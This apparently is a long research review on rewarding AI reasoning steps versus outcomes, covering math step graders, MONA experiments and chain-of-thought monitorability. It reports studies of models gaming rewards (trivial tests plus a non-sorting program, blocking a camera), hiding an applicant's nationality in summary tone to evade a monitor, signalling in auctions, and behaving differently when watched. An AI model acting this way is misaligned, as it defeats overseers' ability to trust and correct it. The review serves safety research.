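| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Unusual | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Rewarding a model for the sum of the chances of success at each step favours the familiar step, even if the model would always find the right continuation. Rewarding each step for how much it raises the chance of success favours the unusual one, because the increases add up to the final chance minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues prove that this reward, called the advantage, preserves the best result for any reference model. Wu and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping, which has the same property, when the developer can observe results. Step rewards therefore needn't penalise unusual ideas, provided that the developer derives the rewards from results in the right way.

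Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that rewarding answers has a worse problem. If a superficial pattern in the training problems predicts the answers and is easier to learn than the reasoning, the model will learn the pattern and fail on unfamiliar problems. They conclude that step graders prevent this, because a model that relies on the pattern can't produce valid steps. But the grader must tell valid steps from merely plausible ones, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* found that many graders can't do so reliably. Chen and colleagues extend their conclusion to imperfect graders only if the grader's shortcuts differ from the model's.

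### Grading whole proofs

Many problems in advanced mathematics ask for a proof and have no short answer to check. When a problem does have a short answer, a model may guess it. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that GPT-5 correctly answered 65.6 per cent of their short-answer olympiad problems but earned only 20.0 per cent of the marks on their advanced proof problems. The proof problems were different and probably harder, so guessing explains only part of the gap.

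Grading a proof means judging a process, which is hard for automatic graders. In Ospanov, Feng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts each gave 48 attempts at olympiad problems a mark out of seven. Their marks were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

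Models often grade well-written proofs too generously. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. It gave full marks to one proof that a grader with both gave a single point. In 80 per cent of the 20 largest disagreements between the two graders, the proof was presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental error.

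A reference solution therefore helps the grader catch polished but wrong solutions. However, it also shows the grader one way of solving the problem, which is why Lightman and colleagues withheld it. *RefGrader* (2025) partly addresses this by giving the grader several reference solutions, which substantially improves its grading and should also make it less likely to favor any one method.

### Valid steps that graders mark down

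The best evidence that step graders discourage useful behaviour concerns self-correction. Yang and colleagues collected solutions with right answers, some free of errors and others in which the model had made a mistake and fixed it. They then measured how often three published graders accepted each kind:

| Grader | No errors | Error made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
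| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Researchers had usually labelled steps only up to the first error, so graders had few examples of a model recovering from a mistake to learn from. The main method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still assumes that one error invalidates everything after it, though the paper sketches an extension that would ignore steps the model has withdrawn. The automatic proof grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* had a similar fault. It gave almost no marks to some correct proofs because the model had first tried an approach that failed, whereas human markers ignored the failed attempt.

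Training a model on such a grader's score would give it little reason to correct itself. If the score is the product of the step ratings and one step is rated 0.1, the total can't exceed 0.1 whatever the model writes next. If the reward were based on the final answer, the correction could raise it from 0 to 1. Similarly, the weak voters in Zurich stuck to a doubtful opinion because changing it would have revealed that they were weak.

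However, the corrected solutions did contain mistakes, so the lower grades were partly justified. Evidence about correct steps is less consistent. According to *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the Skywork grader accepted only 22.7 per cent of correct steps, while the Qwen grader accepted 90.8 per cent but detected 42.9 per cent of faulty ones. Training against the Skywork grader could discourage exploration, while training against the Qwen grader would do more to encourage plausible mistakes.

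These figures also don't separate familiar steps from unfamiliar ones, as a test of conformity must. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) points out that many graders use a single score for both whether a step is wrong and how much it helps. A correct but unusual step could therefore lose marks for seeming unhelpful. Ospanov and colleagues' test can't reveal this, because they made their faulty proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions. A grader that accepted only the reference method could still do well on it.

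*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its human judges to reject a proof that relied on a non-existent or "unpopular" theorem they couldn't immediately find online. This is a sensible defence against invented citations, but it also leads them to reject correct proofs that use obscure results, and a grader trained on their judgements could learn to do the same.

None of these studies measured whether training on step scores made a model's solutions less varied, or whether it taught the model to abandon valid but unusual ideas. Researchers could test this directly with a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically. They could collect proofs that Lean accepts, some using standard methods and some using rare ones, and see whether step graders score the rare ones lower. They could then train one copy of a model on step scores and another on whether Lean accepts its proofs,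 and count how many different methods each copy still uses.

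## Training experiments on agents

Unlike a model that solves a mathematics problem, an AI agent can sometimes influence its own grade, because its early actions affect how a grader will score its later ones. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a small coding task in which this happens. A language model reads a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. A second model scores the tests for correctness. The solution's score is the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

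After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model responded to the sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test checked that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged. The model then wrote a program that returned whatever list it received. The test was correct, and the program passed it without sorting anything. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016.

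Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that it takes at least two steps and no single step is enough. The easy tests gain nothing unless a later program exploits them, and the useless program would fail proper tests. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high score directly, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly.

### Cutting the link between steps

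Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Let r_t be the reward at step t, and let T be the last step. Training then favours actions at step t that increase

r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It favours actions that increase only

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The training is short-sighted because it ignores later rewards, but the overseer looks ahead.

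In the coding task, the score for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the model's program passes 70 per cent of them, while ten copies of an easy test score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Leaving out the length penalty, the total reward is 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 with the thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 with the easy ones, so ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on the weighted test score, which is 0.09 for the thorough tests and 0.08 for the easy ones, so it favours the thorough tests.

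Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same scores for both. The ordinary models earned more reward, but the MONA models wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. For the sorting problem, the MONA model used Python's sorting function.

The experiment shows that step scores don't prevent reward hacking if training still pushes the model to maximise its total score. It doesn't compare process supervision with pure outcome supervision, because the ordinary models received scores for their steps as well as their results.

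Filan (2025) raised a problem with this result when interviewing one of MONA's developers in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. If the grader scored only correctness, ten copies of a correct test would score as well as ten thorough tests, so MONA training wouldn't favour the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the grader probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't tried a grader without this tendency. MONA's success in this task may therefore have depended on the grader giving higher scores to tests that looked like typical good tests, which could also lead it to underrate good tests of an unusual kind.

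MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. Some models wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The length penalty was meant to discourage this.

### Hidden information in loan decisions

In the second task, a model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications and marked "accept" as correct for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

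The ordinary models scored well above 0.4, yet their average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, showing that nationality affected their decisions. MONA's models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to them.

The ordinary models had conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, the summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an English teacher with the same figures warned of "very little disposable income".

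At first, these summaries also influenced an untrained copy of the model. Later in training, the model that wrote the summaries became better than the untrained copy at interpreting them, so training had adapted the two steps to each other.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

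### Blocking a camera

The third task takes place on a grid of 16 squares, where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

Heath (2026) reported the final figures from data released by Farquhar and colleagues in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the behaviour. MONA can therefore remove cheating that an agent has already learned, as well as steer it away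 from discovering how to cheat.

However, the overseer in this task had an unusual advantage, because the researchers computed the best way to do the task as intended and based the forecasts on that solution. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the agent failed more often. They could restore its performance by counting rewards several steps ahead during training, but the cheating returned if they counted too many steps.

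Another experiment was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this, sometimes using the size of an opening bid as a secret signal, but they eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

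MONA stops working if later results influence the forecasts. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the reward for the summary. The model learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, so nationality affected the decisions again.

This result conflicts with the research on mathematics, where Math-Shepherd takes its step scores from results and Jia and colleagues showed how to do so without changing the best behaviour. Step scores taken from results can preserve a good idea that the overseer doesn't understand, but if the measure of results is faulty, they also preserve a hack that she doesn't understand.

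Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to score an action, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| She asks whether it would help her finish the task herself | Plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Plans whose value she can see |
| She asks a prediction market or a research team | Plans whose value they can see, including hacks they don't tell her about |
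| She finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | Also ways to nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The same as under ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. The third can fail if the forecasters predict results well but nobody asks how those results will come about. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. Filan gives the example of an agent that sets up a company whose profits will come from misconduct. The danger is that an overseer will foresee the profits but not the misconduct, and approve. An overseer who foresees both will refuse, and one who foresees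 neither has no special reason to approve.

The developer must also decide how much the agent does between judgements. Lindner suggests using the longest period in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or start a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. A longer period gives the agent more room to find good methods, but also to deceive the overseer.

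### What an agent loses when it depends on another's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer when she scores each action by how well she would do if she took over afterwards. If training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as she would. It may do better because it compares all the available actions at every step, while she may not have thought of the best one.

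The proof also shows that the improvement is limited. Suppose the overseer has the same abilities as the reference model in the earlier example of a familiar and an unusual first step. She scores the familiar step at 90 per cent and the unusual one at 50, so MONA teaches the agent to choose the familiar one. The agent then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the overseer. It could succeed 100 per cent of the time by taking the unusual step and always finding the right second one.

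Prat's manager ignores useful information because acting on it would make him look less able. The agent in this example has no such motive, but its information also goes unused because the overseer can't see its value. The overseer could let the agent explain its proposal before she scores it. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely, since the agent may learn to give persuasive explanations instead of good ones.

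Their example of what MONA might lose is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a mistake, but it proved brilliant. Filan doubts this is the best example, because Lee thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it. Other moves that Go programs discovered look bad until a player has followed them for about ten turns. An overseer who looked that far ahead might approve them.

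Lindner expects MONA to miss some exceptionally good actions but still allow performance well beyond human level, because judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. This is a reason for optimism only about ideas that an expert can recognise as good before anyone tries them.

The experiments provide little evidence about the size of this loss. In all three tasks, the researchers deliberately chose a faulty measure of results, so an agent that ignored later results had an advantage. The overseer made random errors in the camera task but did not systematically undervalue good actions in any task.

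The loan task comes closest to showing the problem. MONA rewarded the model only for leaving nationality out of the summary, never for including useful facts, yet the model still made good decisions. Lindner thought this was partly because the applications were short, with only about five to ten relevant facts. In a long file, a model might leave out an important fact because only the later decision would have shown that it mattered.

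### Attempts to learn the overseer's forecasts

Heath replaced the ideal forecasts in the camera task with learned ones. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another whether it belonged to cheating. The reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once, so the results don't measure how much performance is lost by using MONA. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can hardly do anything has little chance to cheat. Longer training might have made the agents competent or led them to cheat. The second classifier also had to recognise cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work even when the overseer can't.

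### Step-by-step rubrics

Other researchers score agents' steps with rubrics (written lists of criteria). Most want to find out which steps deserve credit for a result, whereas MONA aims to keep later results out of the reward. *TRCA* (2026) is for tasks where few attempts succeed. It scores how each action changes the situation and combines this score with the final result. An agent could therefore still gain from preparing a hack in one step and using it in another.

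*DRACO* (2026) addresses tasks where nobody can check success, so a changing rubric has to replace the result. *ARCO* (2026) trains the rubric and the agent together. Updating a grader this way may stop an agent from exploiting outdated scores, but in the frozen-grader illustration, refitting the grader didn't restore honest reports.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, says step graders favor plausible steps because their training doesn't tie their scores to anything they can check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that use a tool because the procedure requires it and then ignore what the tool returns. A rubric that checks only whether the agent used the tool would give such an agent full marks.

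### The same data, different conclusions

Checking only the final result also has a weakness when nobody knows the right answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical data under different descriptions. In the medical task, 20,000 invented health records showed that an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Each agent analysed the records in separate runs with the exposure described as alcohol, as COVID-19 vaccination, and as an unnamed "exposure X". Separate questions had confirmed that all four agents considered alcohol the most likely of the three to cause this cancer and vaccination the least likely.

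Three of the four agents consistently concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was alcohol, but not when it was vaccination. Many reached the second conclusion by adjusting for medical visits and medication use after the exposure. This looks careful, but it hid part of the harm. Yang then built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment created a false appearance of harm. The table gives the share of final answers that used the mistaken adjustment:

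| Agent | Exposure harmful: alcohol | Exposure harmful: vaccine | Exposure harmless: alcohol | Exposure harmless: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the adjustment more often for the vaccine than for alcohol when it hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it made the exposure look harmful. An agent could reasonably let its earlier beliefs affect how much evidence it demands, but a belief about which adjustment is correct for vaccines or alcohol can't explain that reversal. The agents also searched selectively. When the exposure was harmful, Claude ran about one further command after first fitting the correct analysis for alcohol, and between four and five for vaccination.

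Yang found similar differences between the agents' conclusions about election fraud in the United States and in Venezuela, and between their forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a Turkish attack on Cyprus. The evidence of selective searching was weaker in these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent, though its conclusions about election fraud still changed with the country.

Each agent reported its chosen analysis, its estimate, its conclusion and its confidence, but not the beliefs it started with. Someone reading one report on the vaccine would see a plausible adjustment and have no reason to suspect that the agent would have treated alcohol differently. Yang recommends examining both agents' conclusions and how they reach them. That may not be enough if the examiner shares the agent's beliefs. A step grader who also thought vaccines harmless might approve the mistaken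 adjustment, and training on her scores would encourage it.

GLM found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12 per cent of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. Yang reduced the gap to 72 points by clarifying that the agent should estimate the total effect, and to 54 by also telling it that the visits and medication use occurred after the exposure.

Yang exposed the bias much as Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hidden use of nationality, by changing one label and keeping everything else the same. Developers can use this check without knowing the right answer or judging individual steps, but they have to suspect which label matters.

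### What small environments can show

In a small environment, researchers know what the agent should do and can tell when it cheats. The MONA experiments therefore show convincingly that ordinary training can teach a language model to coordinate a hack across two steps, even when a grader scores both. They can't show how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers designed the tasks so that hacking was possible and rewarded. In the coding task, the researchers also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it would have room to improve.

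The two language-model tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model by 2026. Lindner told Filan that the team had first tried more complex tasks, but the agents of the time rarely found sensible strategies that training could reinforce. He considered the lack of realistic demonstrations the main gap in the work. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

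Filan proposed an experiment that would measure the loss in performance more directly. Researchers would train a Go program on forecasts from another program that plays like a good amateur, then see how much stronger than the amateur-level program it became. Because Go has an exact measure of success, they could compare the first program with one trained on wins and count the good moves that the forecasts had kept it from learning.

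## What developers have observed when graders saw a model's reasoning

Farquhar and colleagues designed their tasks so that cheating would be rewarded. AI companies' own training runs are far larger and offer some evidence of what happens when a developer reads a model's reasoning without rewarding it. This evidence is observational, like the evidence from the Federal Reserve. In the most informative cases, graders had access to the reasoning by mistake, and researchers looked for damage afterwards.

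### Why OpenAI reads the reasoning but aims not to grade it

OpenAI uses other AI models, called monitors, to search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an important part of the company's safety strategy. In training, however, OpenAI aims to reward a model based on its actions and answers, without grading its reasoning.

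OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect ungraded reasoning to be informative. Training never punishes the model for what it writes there, so the reasoning works as a private space. Training also favours whatever reasoning leads to well-rewarded answers, so the text should contain thinking that the answer depends on. Rewarding the reasoning can make it a worse guide to what a model does. OpenAI researchers warned of this in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025, and Google later observed it in a small training run, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

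Other developers have moved towards the same policy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. The "all else equal" condition leaves developers free to do so when they think the benefit is large enough.

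### How much the reasoning reveals

A monitor tries to predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 findings, scores how well it does so:

score = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it clears)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts. A monitor that never flags anything is right 90 per cent of the time but scores 0 because it catches no cheats. A monitor that catches 80 of the cheats and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

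OpenAI ran monitors in 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor had to detect that the hint had influenced the answer. In others, experts had listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to work out which one the model had used. The remaining tests involved something the researchers could measure independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

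In almost every environment, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that had only the model's actions and final outputs. They also improved faster when they had more time to think. A monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In the March 2025 work, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o, an older model, was very effective at catching reward hacking by the company's most advanced model at the time.

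Reading a model's reasoning therefore helps a developer with what Prat calls sorting, and she can learn about the model's motives as well as its ability. But monitors scored very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The tests may also be less realistic than actual work, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Reading the reasoning the model wrote before replying helped monitors more than reading the reply alone. This fits the idea that models are more candid where nobody grades them, although the reasoning also gives monitors more to read.

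Training on results might still damage the reasoning indirectly. A length limit, for instance, encourages shorter reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, the monitorability score rose at first and then changed little. Two runs can't settle the question, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier research on it as inconsistent.

### Training runs in which graders had the reasoning by mistake

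In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had not always kept to its policy. It had built a program to detect whether graders could read a model's reasoning, and when it checked past training runs, it found that some graders had read the reasoning of several recent models. These graders scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale. A technical error gave graders the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted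 to avoid this.

Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, praised OpenAI in the same article for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI made its own disclosure later. Outsiders could not check, and OpenAI itself needed a special program to find out.

Redwood suggests that Anthropic could have caught the larger error by reading exactly what the graders received in 100 random samples. If an error affects 8 per cent of episodes, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. If it affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent. A developer can check many more episodes automatically by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes. Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of test when they changed only an applicant's nationality.

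Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes and assesses how OpenAI then looked for damage. OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected.

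Finally, OpenAI described experiments that tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more graded samples than any released model had received, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have done much harm.

The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest of these cases to a controlled experiment. OpenAI didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it could only compare earlier and later stages of the same training, and much else changed between them.

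Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's do, but he doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers affects both. A comment on Redwood's article quotes a statement that the large error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Researchers could learn more by comparing the models' reasoning on those tasks with their reasoning on software engineering, which the error didn't affect. The comparison would miss any damage that had spread from those tasks to software engineering.

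### What OpenAI's checks can and cannot exclude

Redwood broadly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer says the investigation removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The checks rule out a large and easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility. They are less effective at ruling out a small effect on each score, or damage that the monitorability score doesn't measure.

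Consider the comparison of graders. If two graders without the reasoning disagree in 3 per cent of cases because of small differences in their instructions, the comparison can't show whether access to the reasoning changes another 1 per cent of scores. That could still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The number of tokens in attempts whose scores had changed could then be as high as

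1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion

Redwood thinks this may be more training than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds.

Rare statements are even harder to check. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the graders had marked it down only in those, the penalties would have applied to 15 in every million training attempts. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, but 1.5 per cent of 0.1 per cent is 0.0015 per cent.) If the model then stopped mentioning such goals but its reasoning didn't otherwise change, the monitorability score could stay the same. Redwood puts the chance that the accidents suppressed such statements at perhaps 3 per cent.

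Even then, a monitor would probably detect when the model was about to do something harmful. The developer would mainly have lost evidence about the model's goals, and she needs that evidence to decide whether to trust the model and how to train the next one.

Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence it hasn't published. Redwood notes that OpenAI staff may already have read enough of the reasoning to rule out the scenario above, and that OpenAI added several important details after seeing a draft of the review. But the reviewer says the case would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence.

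### Should scores for reasoning ever enter training?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest view in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the results of any tool they use to inspect that process. They need those tools to detect misbehavior, and a tool used in training can no longer serve as an independent check.

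*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects arguments for and against such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. John Wentworth extends the objection to outputs, since rewarding answers that look good also rewards bad answers that look good. If he is right, Mowshowitz draws the line between outputs and reasoning in the wrong place.

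Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also questions the same distinction. He argues that all training relies on some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for a model's internal workings. Those workings might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether the model acted well only because it knew it was in training. Nanda considers the question empirical.

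The article tentatively favours using some of these scores in training and reserving others for evaluation. For example, a developer with two monitors could train on one and use the other to check whether the apparent improvement is real. This check stays independent only if the monitors don't share blind spots and the developer doesn't keep adjusting the training until the second monitor's scores improve too.

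Mowshowitz's rule would also forbid much of what researchers call process supervision, because the step graders used in mathematics score written reasoning. The rule and process supervision conflict less if the model writes a proof for grading and does its rough work separately, ungraded. But Redwood points out that training on outputs can also change the reasoning, so grading only the proof may not fully shield the rough work.

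Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, and their co-authors propose rewarding the reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information, which is

(doubt about the output before reading the reasoning) − (doubt that remains afterwards)

If a model accepts a request as often as it refuses, a reader who hasn't seen its reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about the output. If the reasoning lets the reader predict both acceptances and refusals correctly 80 per cent of the time, about 0.72 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.28 bits of information. No grader judges whether the reasoning looks safe or sensible, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

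A model could earn this reward by announcing its answer early without giving its real reasons, but the results suggest that the method does more than encourage early answers. It made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the final answers depend more on the reasoning. Developers who want to keep reasoning readable might therefore do better to reward some property of it than to leave it alone, but the method is new and these tests did not include a frontier training run.

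### Models that solve more without writing

Grading affects what a model writes down, but Redwood expects accidental grading to have little effect on how much the model must write down to solve a problem. By late 2026, that minimum was falling for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues studied the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models solve more without written reasoning when the base model, which developers train to predict text before any reinforcement learning, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

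perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of this first stage of training, so models become harder to monitor as a side effect of improving. Some changes to a model's architecture also make it harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a researcher writing as draganover gathered further evidence linking lower perplexity to reduced monitorability and called on all leading developers to publish their figures.

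Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control what their reasoning contains when asked. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that further training after the first stage made them worse. In their November study, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve this control. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though they describe both of their measures as imperfect.

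The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

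In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected. The December 2025 finding that reasoning is a better guide than actions came from earlier models, and the advantage may be smaller for models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Not grading reasoning can't prevent this, because it protects only the reasoning a model still writes.

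### How far this resembles a principal's promise

Prat's investor is tempted to break her promise not to look at her manager's trades. A developer who has promised not to grade a model's reasoning faces a similar temptation, because if she reads that the model intends to cheat, penalising the thought is an obvious response.

Her promise is easier to keep in one way, because she can read the reasoning herself and still withhold it from the grader. But the accidents, which don't seem to have involved temptation, show that a developer can break this promise without knowing it. Keeping it therefore takes continual checking.

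A broken promise also does harm differently in training than in Prat's model. Prat's manager conforms if he expects the investor to look, whether or not she does. In training, the reasoning has to have actually affected the reward, which can change the model even if nobody intended or noticed it. If the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, nobody has to tell the model about the promise or make it credible.

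Whether a model believes its developer's promise may matter more as models learn to reason about how people evaluate them. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and has recorded an increase in it across safety tests, capability tests and games. The UK institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A model that expects a reader might write more guardedly even if no grader has ever scored its reasoning. Its developer would then need the model to believe her promise, just as Prat's investor needs to be believed.

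OpenAI checked whether monitors could still understand the model, but the harm Prat describes is a worse decision. OpenAI didn't test whether GPT-5.4 had become less willing to act on a good idea that would look odd to a grader. Researchers could test this by giving the two versions of GPT-5.4 Instant problems that are best solved by an unusual method and comparing how often each version uses it.
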